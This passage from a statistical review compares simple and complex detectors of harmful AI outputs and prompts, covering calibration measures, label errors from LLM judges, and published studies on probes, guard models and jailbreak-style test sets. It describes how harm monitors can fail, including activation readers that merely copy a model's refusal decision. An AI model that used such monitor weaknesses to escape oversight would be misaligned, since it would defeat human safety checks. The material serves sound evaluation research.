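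R has no parameters to tune. On average, it never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of outputs and V is the total amount the calibration error rises and falls across the range of scores. If the error jumps between −0.1 and 0.1 ten times, V is 2, and with 1,000 outputs the average shortfall is at most 0.003, compared with a true value of 0.01. If the error changes direction more often than there are outputs, outputs with neighbouring scores no longer have similar errors, and R can be close to zero. For tied scores, which are common with LLM judges, the method averages over every possible order of the tied outputs.

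Chatterjee and Barber tested R on four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. On average over 100 samples, R was closer than four binning rules to a reference value from 50,000 reviews. But R from a single small sample can be far off. For a calibrated detector with evenly spread scores, R has a standard deviation of about 0.18/√n. With 100 outputs, this is 0.018, which is larger than the 0.01 that a real gap of 0.1 would add to R.

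V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, estimates ordinary ECE by predicting whether each score is too low or too high. It splits the test set into five parts and makes the predictions for each part with a recalibration fitted to the other four. If an output's score is predicted to be too low, the output contributes its label minus its score. Otherwise, it contributes its score minus its label. The estimate is the average of these contributions. For example, G gives ten outputs a score of 0.1, and three of them are harmful. If the recalibration correctly predicts that these scores are too low, the ten outputs contribute 3 × 0.9 − 7 × 0.1 = 2 in total, or an average of 0.2 each. If it wrongly predicts that they are too high, the average is −0.2. Because wrong predictions lower the estimate, it cannot exceed the true ECE on average.

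The researcher still has to choose a recalibration method. The default adds small decision trees to temperature scaling and takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 outputs. Berta and colleagues replace negative estimates with 0, which slightly weakens the guarantee for detectors that are almost calibrated.

They tested the method on 176 two-class models with simulated labels, so that the true calibration error was known. V-ECE's median estimate was 84% of the true ECE, compared with 133% for ordinary ECE with 15 equal-width bins and 143% for smooth ECE. For the squared error, the paper's main text conflicts with its appendix. V-ECE is significantly more accurate than debiased ECE according to the main text, but a table in the appendix shows no significant difference, with debiased ECE slightly ahead. Every test set had more than 900 examples, so the results are weak evidence of how the method performs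 on small ones.

The next table applies five of the measures to F, G and H. The last two rows are square roots, which puts them on the same scale as the others:

| Measure | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin per score | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Smooth ECE | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Largest running total | 0.0125 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Debiased ECE, one bin per score | 0.075 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Ranking approach | 0.075 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

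G and H tie on one measure and differ by a factor of more than ten on two others. Even without bins, the result depends on the measure, so a researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results.

### Tests of calibration

The simulation used for ECE can turn any of these measures into a test. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a calibration error at least as large as the observed one. With ECE and one bin per score, p is 0.09 for G and 0.35 for H.

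The ranking approach uses a formula instead of a simulation. It divides √n × R by the square root of the average of p²(1 − p)² and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. In Chatterjee and Barber's simulations, the test's type I error rate stayed near 5% with as few as 100 outputs, and the test detected miscalibration about as often as a much slower kernel-based test. It still needs large errors or large samples to detect miscalibration reliably. For evenly spread scores, 80% power requires a typical gap of roughly 0.23 with 100 outputs, 0.12 with 1,000 and 0.07 with 10,000.

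T-Cal, a test by Lee and colleagues, uses a debiased version of squared ECE. Its theoretical guarantees assume that the harm rate changes smoothly with the score.

*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a test for overconfidence alone. The test adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong labels and divides by the number of outputs, which gives about 1 for a calibrated detector. In a test set of 1,000, one wrong label at a confidence of 0.9999 adds 10 to the result but would barely change the ECE. The normal approximation is poor in small samples. With 100 outputs, calibrated detectors exceeded the three-standard-error limit in 0.70% of simulations, instead of the 0.13% expected under that approximation. The test checks confidence in the label, not the probability of harm.

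Passing any of these tests is weak evidence of good calibration, both because the tests have low power and because some miscalibration can't be detected with any number of outputs. Suppose a detector's scores are all close to 0.5 and no two outputs have the same score. If every output has a 50% chance of being harmful, the detector is almost perfectly calibrated. If harm is certain at a random half of the scores and impossible at the rest, the squared calibration error is about 0.25. The labels look like coin tosses in both cases, because the researcher sees only one label per score. Any estimate of the error will therefore be off by about 0.125 or more, on average, in at least one of the two cases. Chatterjee and Barber give a general version of this result.

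Few real detectors behave like the second one, but ruling it out requires an assumption about smoothness. The problem does not arise for a judge with nine possible scores, because each score occurs many times. Failing a valid test is much stronger evidence than passing one, because a calibrated detector rarely fails, but the failure may reflect an error too small to matter.

### Comparing two detectors

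Comparing two detectors' calibration requires a test of the difference between them rather than a separate test of each, for the same reason that separate confidence intervals are not enough to compare two AUROCs. Suppose G and H had scored 40 outputs in the same pattern as the original 20. G would fail the ECE test (p = 0.006) and H would pass (p = 0.12), but their debiased squared errors would differ by 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.03. The data would show that G is miscalibrated, but not that it is worse calibrated than H.

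The paired bootstrap can estimate that standard error for any measure. Resampling inflates calibration error, so the interval should be centred on the original difference and take only its width from the bootstrap. If both detectors are almost perfectly calibrated, even this interval is rough, because the differences are not normally distributed.

A measure that overstates calibration error can still rank detectors correctly. Berta and colleagues ranked eight models for each dataset, and their appendix reports that ordinary ECE with 15 equal-width bins ordered 85% of the pairs correctly, while V-ECE ordered 78%. They explain that an overestimate shared by all the models does not change their order. But the overestimate may differ between a probe with evenly spread scores and a guard model with nearly all its scores close to 0, because chance inflates the probe's ECE more.

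Comparing Brier scores avoids the choice of a calibration measure. The Brier score doesn't use bins, and is 0.225 for G and 0.1975 for H. Because it is an average over outputs, the test subtracts one detector's squared error from the other's for each output, then divides the average difference by its standard error. The result is 0.0275/0.033 = 0.82, which gives a p-value of 0.41. If the pattern held, 80% power would require about 230 outputs. The log loss leads to the same conclusion, with a difference of 0.082 and a standard error of 0.093. It is riskier for detectors that give scores of almost exactly 0 or 1, because one confident mistake can decide the comparison.

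Because the Brier score also rewards discrimination, researchers need to compare its parts too, and the isotonic fit separates them without bins. The calibration error is the amount by which the Brier score would fall if the isotonic probabilities replaced the scores. Discrimination is how much lower the Brier score of those probabilities is than that of a constant score equal to the prevalence. The table applies this to G and H and to the two detectors in the nine-output example:

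| Detector | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.225 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.188 |
| H | 0.198 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Simple | 0.206 | 0.057 | 0.099 | 0.247 |
| Complex | 0.107 | 0.051 | 0.191 | 0.247 |

Calibration accounts for the whole gap between G and H, so recalibration could remove it. In the nine-output example, discrimination accounts for 0.093 of the 0.099 gap, so recalibrating both detectors would barely narrow it. Recalibrating only the simple detector would close more than half of the gap, but only because the complex detector would keep its calibration error.

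In small samples, the isotonic fit exaggerates both calibration error and discrimination because it follows chance patterns in the labels. In tests by Berta and colleagues, the median estimate of the calibration part was 4.3 times the true value, although most of the models had little true calibration error. Researchers should therefore bootstrap the paired difference in each part as well as in the total.

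## What do wrong harm labels do to the comparison?

Every method so far compares scores with labels and assumes the labels are correct. A label is wrong if it differs from what a careful reading of the test set's labelling rule would give. People, LLM judges and string-matching programs all make such errors. How the errors affect a comparison depends mainly on whether they are related to the detectors' scores.

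### Random errors shrink every difference

Suppose a share a of the outputs labelled harmful are really benign, and a share b of those labelled benign are really harmful. Within each true class, the errors have nothing to do with the scores. The measured AUROC compares a random output labelled harmful with a random output labelled benign, and there are four kinds of such pairs. For a detector with a true AUROC of A, they are:

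| Labelled harmful, really | Labelled benign, really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | benign | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| benign | benign | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| harmful | harmful | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| benign | harmful | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b).

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove an equivalent formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.02, the factor 1 − a − b is 0.78. Detectors with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 then appear to have AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.81, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.05 to 0.039. A perfect detector would appear to have an AUROC of 0.89.

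Errors of this kind do not change which detector has the higher AUROC, as long as a + b is below 1. Two equally good detectors still have equal measured AUROCs, so the DeLong test remains valid. But the test loses power, and the researcher needs at least 1.6 times as many outputs to detect a gap that has shrunk to 0.78 times its true size. In a non-inferiority test, the shrinkage favours the simple detector, because a true loss of 0.03 appears as 0.023. To correct for this, the researcher would have to shrink the margin by the same factor.

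The shares a and b depend on prevalence as well as on the labeller. Suppose a labeller calls 2% of benign outputs harmful and 10% of harmful outputs benign:

| Prevalence | a | b | True AUROC of 0.95 appears as | True AUROC of 0.90 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 17% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 69% | 0.1% | 0.64 | 0.62 |

When harm is rare, most outputs that this labeller marks as harmful are benign. AUROC is independent of prevalence only if the labels are right.

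Performance at a low FPR suffers even more. The measured FPR is (1 − b) × FPR + b × TPR, because harmful outputs labelled benign count as false alarms when a detector catches them. If 2% of the outputs labelled benign are harmful (b = 0.02), any detector that catches more than half of the harmful outputs has a measured FPR above 1%. At a measured FPR of 1%, even a perfect detector therefore catches only half of the harmful outputs. If 20% of the outputs labelled harmful are also benign (a = 0.20), its measured TPR is 40%.

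Random label errors also distort measured calibration. When a perfectly calibrated detector gives outputs a 0.95 probability of being harmful, the labeller in the table labels only 86% of them harmful, so the detector looks overconfident. Recalibrating it on these labels would make its probabilities less accurate.

Real errors are probably not this random, since labellers make more mistakes on borderline outputs. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies the general case, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the item. The simple formula does not hold in that case.

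### Errors that favour one detector

A label error can reverse a comparison if one detector tends to make the same mistake as the labeller. In this invented example, two detectors are tested on four harmful outputs (h1 to h4) and four benign ones (b1 to b4), with labels from an LLM judge. The judge wrongly labels h4, a set of dangerous instructions in polite language, as benign, and b1, a blunt news report about a crime, as harmful.

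| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge's label** | harmful | harmful | harmful | benign | harmful | benign | benign | benign |
| **Complex** | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Simple** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With correct labels, the simple detector orders 15 of 16 pairs correctly and the complex one 13, so their AUROCs are 0.94 and 0.81. With the judge's labels, the simple detector's AUROC falls to 0.69, while the complex detector's rises to 1 because it makes the same mistakes as the judge, scoring h4 low and b1 high. If the same shares of labels had been wrong but the errors had been unrelated to the scores, the expected AUROCs would have been 0.72 for the simple detector and 0.66 for the complex one, so the simple detector would still have been ahead on average.

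The DeLong test cannot reveal the problem because it uses only scores and labels, which would be the same if the judge were right and the complex detector really were better. With 40 outputs of each label in the same pattern, z is 5.1 in favour of the worse detector, and more data would increase it. A calibration check has the same limitation. Suppose a detector scores 200 outputs at 0.9 and the judge labels 180 of them harmful, but a careful person would label only 140. The detector appears perfectly calibrated, although its score is 20 percentage points too high.

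Labels made by string matching can favour a simple detector in the same way. Suppose a program labels a response benign if it contains "I cannot" and harmful otherwise. A word-count regression can learn that phrase and agree with nearly every label, including the wrong ones. A guard model that correctly recognizes harmless answers without the phrase, or harmful ones with it, would be marked wrong on those answers.

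Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found such an effect in tests of methods for detecting wrong answers. They compared eight methods on four datasets and four language models, and changed only how they labelled answers as right or wrong. Some of the seven labelling methods measured word overlap with a reference answer, and some of these tended to mark long answers as wrong. With those labels, using an answer's length as the score was competitive with more sophisticated methods, but length came last when LLM judges provided the labels.

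Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers to find out which labels to trust. LLM judges agreed best with these people, so the paper recommends them as labellers. But it warns that using the same model as both labeller and detector could inflate that detector's result. This warning matters more than the recommendation for harmful outputs, because the complex detector is often a language model. The paper also describes AUROC as noisy but unbiased when label errors are random. That is true of the order of the detectors, but random errors move the AUROCs themselves towards 0.5.

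Anyone who can choose the labeller can exploit these effects. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that choosing the labelling method after the fact can put a chosen detection method in the top three more often.

### How reliable are automatic labels?

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, checked Llama Guard's labels against those of a judge based on a DeepSeek model. Both labelled the same 400 responses to harmful requests:

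| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard: unsafe** | 36 | 26 |
| **Llama Guard: safe** | 13 | 325 |

Llama Guard and the DeepSeek judge agree on 361 responses, or 90%. However, most of these are responses that both label safe. Of the 62 responses that Llama Guard labels unsafe, the DeepSeek judge labels 26 safe. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if each judge had assigned the same number of each label at random. Here e is 0.76, so kappa is only 0.59.

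Nobody knows which judge is right more often. If the DeepSeek judge were always right, Llama Guard's labels would have an a of 0.42 and a b of 0.04. With random errors at those rates, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would have a measured AUROC of 0.74.

Human labels give better estimates of a and b. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people labelled 185 randomly sampled responses without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 182 of the 183 responses that both could classify as unsafe or not. Against their final labels, the main LLM judge made seven mistakes, including calling six safe responses unsafe. The published kappa of 0.78 implies that 15 of the 185 responses were unsafe and that the judge flagged 20. Six of those 20 flags were wrong, so a was about 30%, even though the judge was right on 96% of responses.

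High agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. Two judges in *Before You Continue* (2026) agreed on 939 of 986 responses, with a kappa of 0.90, but the paper notes that this measures only their consistency. On another set of labels in the paper, a comparison with a human annotator gave a kappa of 0.53.

Judges from different companies can also share mistakes. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), pairs of students and three large language models rated responses to 984 prompts for harmfulness. The models' rankings were more similar to each other (0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical) than to the students' (0.53 to 0.60). On 85 prompts that experts also rated, the experts' rankings were closer to the students' (0.66) than to any model's (0.44 to 0.57), which suggests that the students were not the ones in error. Labels from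 one company's judge may therefore favour another company's guard model, although the models tested date from 2024 and newer ones may be closer to human raters.

The mistakes also depend on the kind of response. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese-language responses. All seven missed most of the unsafe responses to prompts that used acrostics, in which the first letters of the lines spell out a message. If one of these judges supplied the labels, a detector that caught the responses it missed would appear to raise false alarms, while a word list would probably miss them too and appear correct.

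In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), three judges ranked some of the models differently. The paper also used the same model to reward another model during training and to judge it in the test, which it lists as a limitation. A guard model trained on a judge's labels and tested on more labels from that judge has a similar advantage, because it has learned the judge's mistakes.

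### A labeller that brought four detectors close to chance

After the TriviaQA comparison described earlier, Mittal and Mittal also tested their four detectors of wrong answers on 200 TruthfulQA questions per model. A program labelled each answer by comparing its words with multiple-choice options. The AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA, where seven of the eight confidence intervals included 0.5.

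They blame the labeller because it marked about 60% of the answers as correct, while models of this size usually get less than 30% right. This is good evidence that many labels were wrong. If 30% of the answers were really correct, at least half of those labelled correct were wrong.

But random errors at that minimum rate would halve each AUROC's distance from 0.5. If the detectors worked as well as they did on TriviaQA, their measured AUROCs would then be about 0.60 to 0.70, still above all eight results. The labeller may have made more errors than this minimum, or errors related to the scores. The detectors may also really be worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. Three of the four detectors rely on inconsistency between answers, so they could miss a misconception that a model repeats every time. Mittal and Mittal did not relabel the answers, so we cannot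 tell from their results which of these explanations apply.

### Labels that image size can predict

Labels can mislead even when they are correct. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six test sets that label a combination of an image and a request as safe or unsafe. In the chat part of the MSSBench test set, a rule that classifies an image as unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. Only one of seven commercial models was clearly better, at 88.4%. These labels apply to situations rather than AI outputs, but the same problem could arise with outputs.

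The rule works because the safe photographs came from an existing collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where the images were larger. It would be useless for judging new situations. Someone comparing simple and complex detectors on this test set could conclude that a detector using one number is nearly as good as a large model.

Barrios and Barrios built a corrected set of 88 pairs with matching image sizes. The matching sizes forced the rule to score 50%, while the seven models scored 66.5% to 92.0%. The ranking of the 14 smaller models they also tested changed somewhat between the full and corrected sets, with a rank correlation of 0.71. This change doesn't show that the models had used image size, because when Barrios and Barrios gave every image the same dimensions, the AUROCs of the two best small models fell by only 0.013 and 0.006. The corrected set is also small, so some of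 the reordering may be due to chance.

### What it costs to check the labels

The most useful check is to have people label a random subsample without seeing the scores or the automatic labels. To estimate a and b, the researcher should sample separately from the outputs labelled harmful and those labelled benign. The 20 flagged responses in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* give a 95% interval for a of 15% to 52%. With 200 outputs labelled harmful, and a estimated at 20%, the interval would extend about 6 percentage points either side.

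If the errors are random, the researcher can divide the measured AUROC gap by 1 − a − b to estimate the true gap. The standard error grows by the same factor, so this does not make an insignificant gap significant. If the errors are related to the scores, the correction is wrong, and the researcher has to compare the detectors on the human labels. In the earlier example, detecting an AUROC difference of 0.03 took about 880 outputs, half of them harmful. Labeling them with three annotators, at two minutes per label, takes 88 hours.

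A smaller subsample can at least show signs that the judge's labels favour one detector. The researcher counts how often each detector agrees with the judge on the outputs that the judge labelled wrongly. If the complex detector agrees on 80% of them and the simple one on 40%, the judge's labels favour the complex detector. Relabelling only the outputs on which two judges disagree would take less work, but it would miss outputs that both judges label wrongly.

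Using several annotators reduces random errors. If three people each make independent mistakes on 10% of outputs, their majority label is wrong on only 2.8%. Using more annotators does not help when they all misread an unclear rule in the same way, and it takes much more work. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people labelled 27,819 cases as allow, warn, review or refuse. They agreed on 85.5%, and 4,964 cases went to a further review, including 932 in which the two people agreed with each other but a model disagreed with them.

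Some disagreements have no clear answer. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), three people fully agreed on only 726 of 1,000 items. Dropping the disputed items would leave cleaner labels but an easier test, so it is better to report results both with and without them. Researchers should also publish the full table of agreements, as Shen and colleagues did, because a single agreement percentage hides disagreement about the rare harmful outputs.

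Repeating the comparison with each source of labels takes little extra work once the labels exist. If the complex detector wins with labels from people, from an unrelated judge and from string matching, shared mistakes are an unlikely explanation. If the winner changes, the human labels should count most, provided there are enough of them. The researcher should choose the main source in advance, as with the non-inferiority margin and the bins.

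## What have comparisons of simple and complex detectors found?

Complex detectors beat simple ones by 0.20 AUROC in some published comparisons and by almost nothing in others. The choice of test set explains much of this variation. In most of these studies the detectors classified prompts, but in two they classified AI outputs, and simple methods did well in both.

### Text overlap against LLM judges

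*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 existing methods of scoring outputs for harm, using more than 3,500 prompt-response pairs. Each harmful prompt came with four harmful responses and eight harmless ones, which were safe, irrelevant or useless. Each method received a score from 0 to 1, with high scores for ranking the harmful responses above the harmless ones. Like AUROC, this score rewards correct order, but it is a different measure.

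ROUGE and METEOR, two measures built to grade summaries and translations, scored higher than the LLM judges. ROUGE counts the words or phrases that an output shares with a reference text, in this case a harmful answer to the same prompt. METEOR also accepts word stems and synonyms as matches. No existing method scored above 0.823.

The judges' main weakness was giving too high a rating to responses that agreed to a harmful request but provided nothing useful, such as "Sure, here is a detailed plan" with no plan after it. They did this even when their instructions said to treat such responses as harmless. A response like this shares few words with a real harmful answer, so its ROUGE score is low.

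Text overlap works only for a fixed list of test prompts, because a developer has no harmful reference answer for a prompt that a user has just written, so it is not a realistic alternative to a guard model. The result also depends on the labelling rule, because the judges would be right under a rule that counts any agreement to help as harmful. After Yang and colleagues wrote more detailed criteria into the instructions and fine-tuned a judge on 300 examples, it scored higher than every existing method. The 3,500 pairs come from only about 280 prompts, with 12 or 13 responses each, so a confidence interval for any of these gaps should come from resampling prompts, not pairs.

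### Word counts against probes on sycophantic responses

A sycophantic response gives in to a user at the expense of truth. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees and the user objects. The tested model, Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1, then either gave in or held its position. For each model and each type of conversation, they kept 500 responses of each kind. They trained linear probes on the activations and a logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts, with these AUROCs:

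| Model and conversation | Linear probe | Word counts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, facts | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Llama, facts | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

Each figure is an average over five random splits, with about 100 responses in each test set. The paper gives no interval for the gaps, but Hanley and McNeil's formula allows a rough estimate. If the correlation between the two AUROCs is 0.5, the standard error of the gap on one test set is between 0.016 and 0.036, depending on the row. Averaging five splits could at best reduce this to between 0.007 and 0.016. The gap of 0.08 would therefore probably be statistically significant in a paired test. The gap of 0.03 might not be, and the two gaps for Gemma probably would not be.

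Classifying responses by word counts worked well partly because assistants that give in tend to use distinctive phrases, such as "You are absolutely right". Baez and colleagues also had a language model cut off each response after the part that showed whether the assistant gave in. This removed much of the text that could have made a word-count classifier less accurate.

GPT-5 supplied the labels, and a person agreed with 88 of 100 of them. If 12% of the labels in each class were wrong at random, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.88. Most of the measured AUROCs are at least that high, so the wrong labels were probably rarer or were related to the text.

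### A Polish classifier and its word-count baseline

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, compared word counts with a neural network on Polish texts and prompts, not AI outputs. The network is a language model with 124 million parameters that checks for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences. One test used about 4,500 validation texts similar to the training data, and the other used 520 prompts written to get past safeguards:

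| | Validation, macro F1 | Validation, micro F1 | Adversarial, macro F1 | Adversarial, micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Word counts** | 0.868 | 0.883 | 0.462 | 0.642 |
| **Neural network** | 0.911 | 0.959 | 0.496 | 0.778 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, while micro F1 pools the decisions for all categories before calculating one score. The network's advantage in macro F1 is 4.3 points on the validation texts and 3.4 points on the adversarial prompts. Górski and colleagues see the network's real value in generalizing to new data, but its macro F1 advantage was no larger on the adversarial prompts.

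The gap in micro F1 did grow, from about 8 points to 14, but it is hard to interpret. Crime is a correct label for 97% of the adversarial prompts, so a classifier that labels every prompt as crime and nothing else has a micro F1 of 0.910 on the test portion, higher than either detector. Macro F1 has the opposite problem because it weights rare categories as much as common ones. The test portion has only four vulgar prompts, but the score for that category makes up a fifth of macro F1.

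The paper does not test the gap between the network and the word counts. Its paired bootstrap (p = 0.011 for micro F1) compares the network with Sójka, another neural classifier of similar size. A gap of 4 points on 4,500 texts would probably be statistically significant in a paired test, but a gap of 3 points on 520 prompts with such rare categories probably would not. Both validation scores are also biased somewhat upward, because the researchers tuned the baseline's thresholds and chose the network's settings on validation data.

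The calibration results also leave out the word-count baseline, so they do not show whether word counts give worse probabilities than a neural network. On the adversarial prompts, the network had an ECE of 0.092 and a Brier score of 0.075, compared with 0.136 and 0.114 for Sójka.

### Fifteen models and 38 ways of reading them

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made the most thorough of these comparisons in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They asked whether a language model's activations reveal that a request is harmful even when the model complies with it. They tested 15 models with 38 methods of turning activations into a harm score, called readers. All of the detectors judged prompts.

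The test set has 1,712 harmful and 536 benign prompts, reworded so that their style suggests the wrong class. Some harmful requests contain slang or misspellings, some come with a persuasive argument, and some are inside a jailbreak, a text meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The benign prompts are harmless requests inside the same kind of jailbreak or ordinary instructions with a violent word added, such as a request for synonyms "that I can murder in my essay's opening paragraph".

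For comparison, the researchers trained three text-only classifiers on the same prompts as the readers. One uses TF-IDF word counts. The other two use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small separate network produces to represent the meaning of a text. The researchers also ran the guard model Llama Guard 3 and the commercial detector Jev without training them.

To compare detection at the same FPR, they treated each model's own refusals as a detector. The median model refused 4.5% of the benign prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. Every other detector got a threshold that flagged as many benign prompts as the model had refused. The table shows medians over the 15 models, with 2,000 training prompts per class for each trained detector and the activations taken at the end of the user's request:

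| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small network on activations | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Small network on embeddings | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Jev | 0.90 | 66.8% |

Latent Guard, which measures whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or the average for harmless ones, ranked prompts worse than word counts did. The linear probe beat word counts by 0.060 in AUROC, and the paired bootstrap interval for that gap was above zero for 14 of the 15 models and below zero for none. But the probe was about level with the logistic regression on sentence embeddings. The interval for the difference between those two was above zero for three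 models and below zero for one. A developer could therefore get most of the probe's advantage over word counts by using sentence embeddings, without access to the main model's activations.

The probe's one clear advantage over the embeddings was on harmful requests with a persuasive argument. Its AUROC on these was 0.11 higher, and the interval for the difference was above zero for all 15 models. This advantage required 2,000 training prompts per class. With 500, the best reader had an overall AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the logistic regression on embeddings.

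Four detectors in the table have an AUROC of about 0.81 but catch between 31.5% and 39.5% of harmful prompts, so their ROC curves differ at low FPRs. Jev did much better on both measures, but it needs a call to an outside service for every prompt. Jev's developer has not published its size or training data, so the result does not show what made it better.

### Readers that copy the model's decision

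Detectors that read a model's activations did better when the activations came from just before the model's reply instead of the end of the request. With activations from just before the reply and only 100 training prompts per class, Latent Guard caught 43.9% of harmful prompts. The interval for its gain over the model's own refusals was above zero for 12 models and below zero for none.

Mishra and colleagues show that this gain comes from reading the model's decision about whether to refuse. They take the prompts that exactly one of two models, A and B, refused. On those prompts, they calculate the AUROC of A's score for A's refusals and of B's score for B's refusals, add the two and subtract 1. The result is 0 if both scores depend only on the prompt. It was 0.49 for a score based directly on the model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal. For Latent Guard, it was 0.05 at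 the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply.

The 38 readers fell into two groups. Those with values of 0.25 or more caught 4 to 10 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did, while those with values of 0.18 or less caught at most 3 points more. A reader that copies the model's decision is a limited check on the model because it will tend to miss the harmful requests that the model answers.

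Some of the gain may not be real either. A program counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a list. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the program had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, harmless versions of what the user wanted, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Part of the readers' apparent gain therefore came from refusals that the program had missed.

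The paired intervals support the main conclusions about word counts, but they may be somewhat too narrow because the bootstrap draws prompts one at a time, and many of the harmful prompts are probably rewordings of the same requests. The 15 models also share one test set, so the 14 wins out of 15 are not independent of each other.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. The linear probe caught about 2 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than the models' refusals, with an interval above zero for one model and below zero for another. The difference is not significant, and there is no non-inferiority or equivalence margin to test it against. Only about 24 benign prompts per model determine the false positive rate, and the published intervals for Latent Guard extend roughly 5 points either way. If the probe's intervals are similar, the probe could be moderately better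 or worse than the refusals.

### Telltale words in the test set

Before using the reworded prompts, the same researchers tested the detectors on 600 held-out prompts from the training sources. Word counts had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, sentence embeddings 0.98 to 0.99, and the readers at least 0.998. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 1.000. On the reworded prompts, the word-count classifier caught 24% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 caught 40%. A developer who tested only on prompts from the training sources could conclude that the word-count classifier is nearly as good as the guard model.

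Simple detectors do well on ordinary test sets because harmful and benign prompts often contain different words. If the harmful prompts are about bombs and malware and the benign ones are about recipes, a detector can separate them by vocabulary alone. XSTest removes this clue by pairing safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

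In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared linear probes with classifiers that use only the text, using XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The best of these text classifiers counts sequences of three to five characters. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each with its own kind of alarming wording, then trained on seven and tested on the eighth. This is especially hard for a text classifier, because the alarming words in the test group may not appear in the training prompts.

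Tsatsos then trained the same kinds of detector on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested them on prompts from OR-Bench, of which 655 are toxic and 1,319 sound harmful but are benign. The text classifier's AUROC was 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench. The probes' AUROCs and their leads over it were:

| Model | XSTest AUROC | Lead | OR-Bench AUROC | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 |
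| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text classifier in all eight groups. Tsatsos warns that the intervals for these results are too narrow, because any two training sets share six of their seven groups. But leads this large and consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

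On OR-Bench, three of the four leads shrank, and Llama's almost disappeared, falling to 0.03. The separate bootstrap intervals for Llama's probe and the text classifier overlap, but this does not show whether the remaining gap is real. Based on the class sizes, the standard error of the gap is about 0.017 if the correlation between the two AUROCs is 0.2, which gives a p-value of 0.09. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.013 and the p-value is 0.03. Determining whether the gap is statistically significant therefore requires a paired test on the actual scores.

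### When a new test set reverses the result

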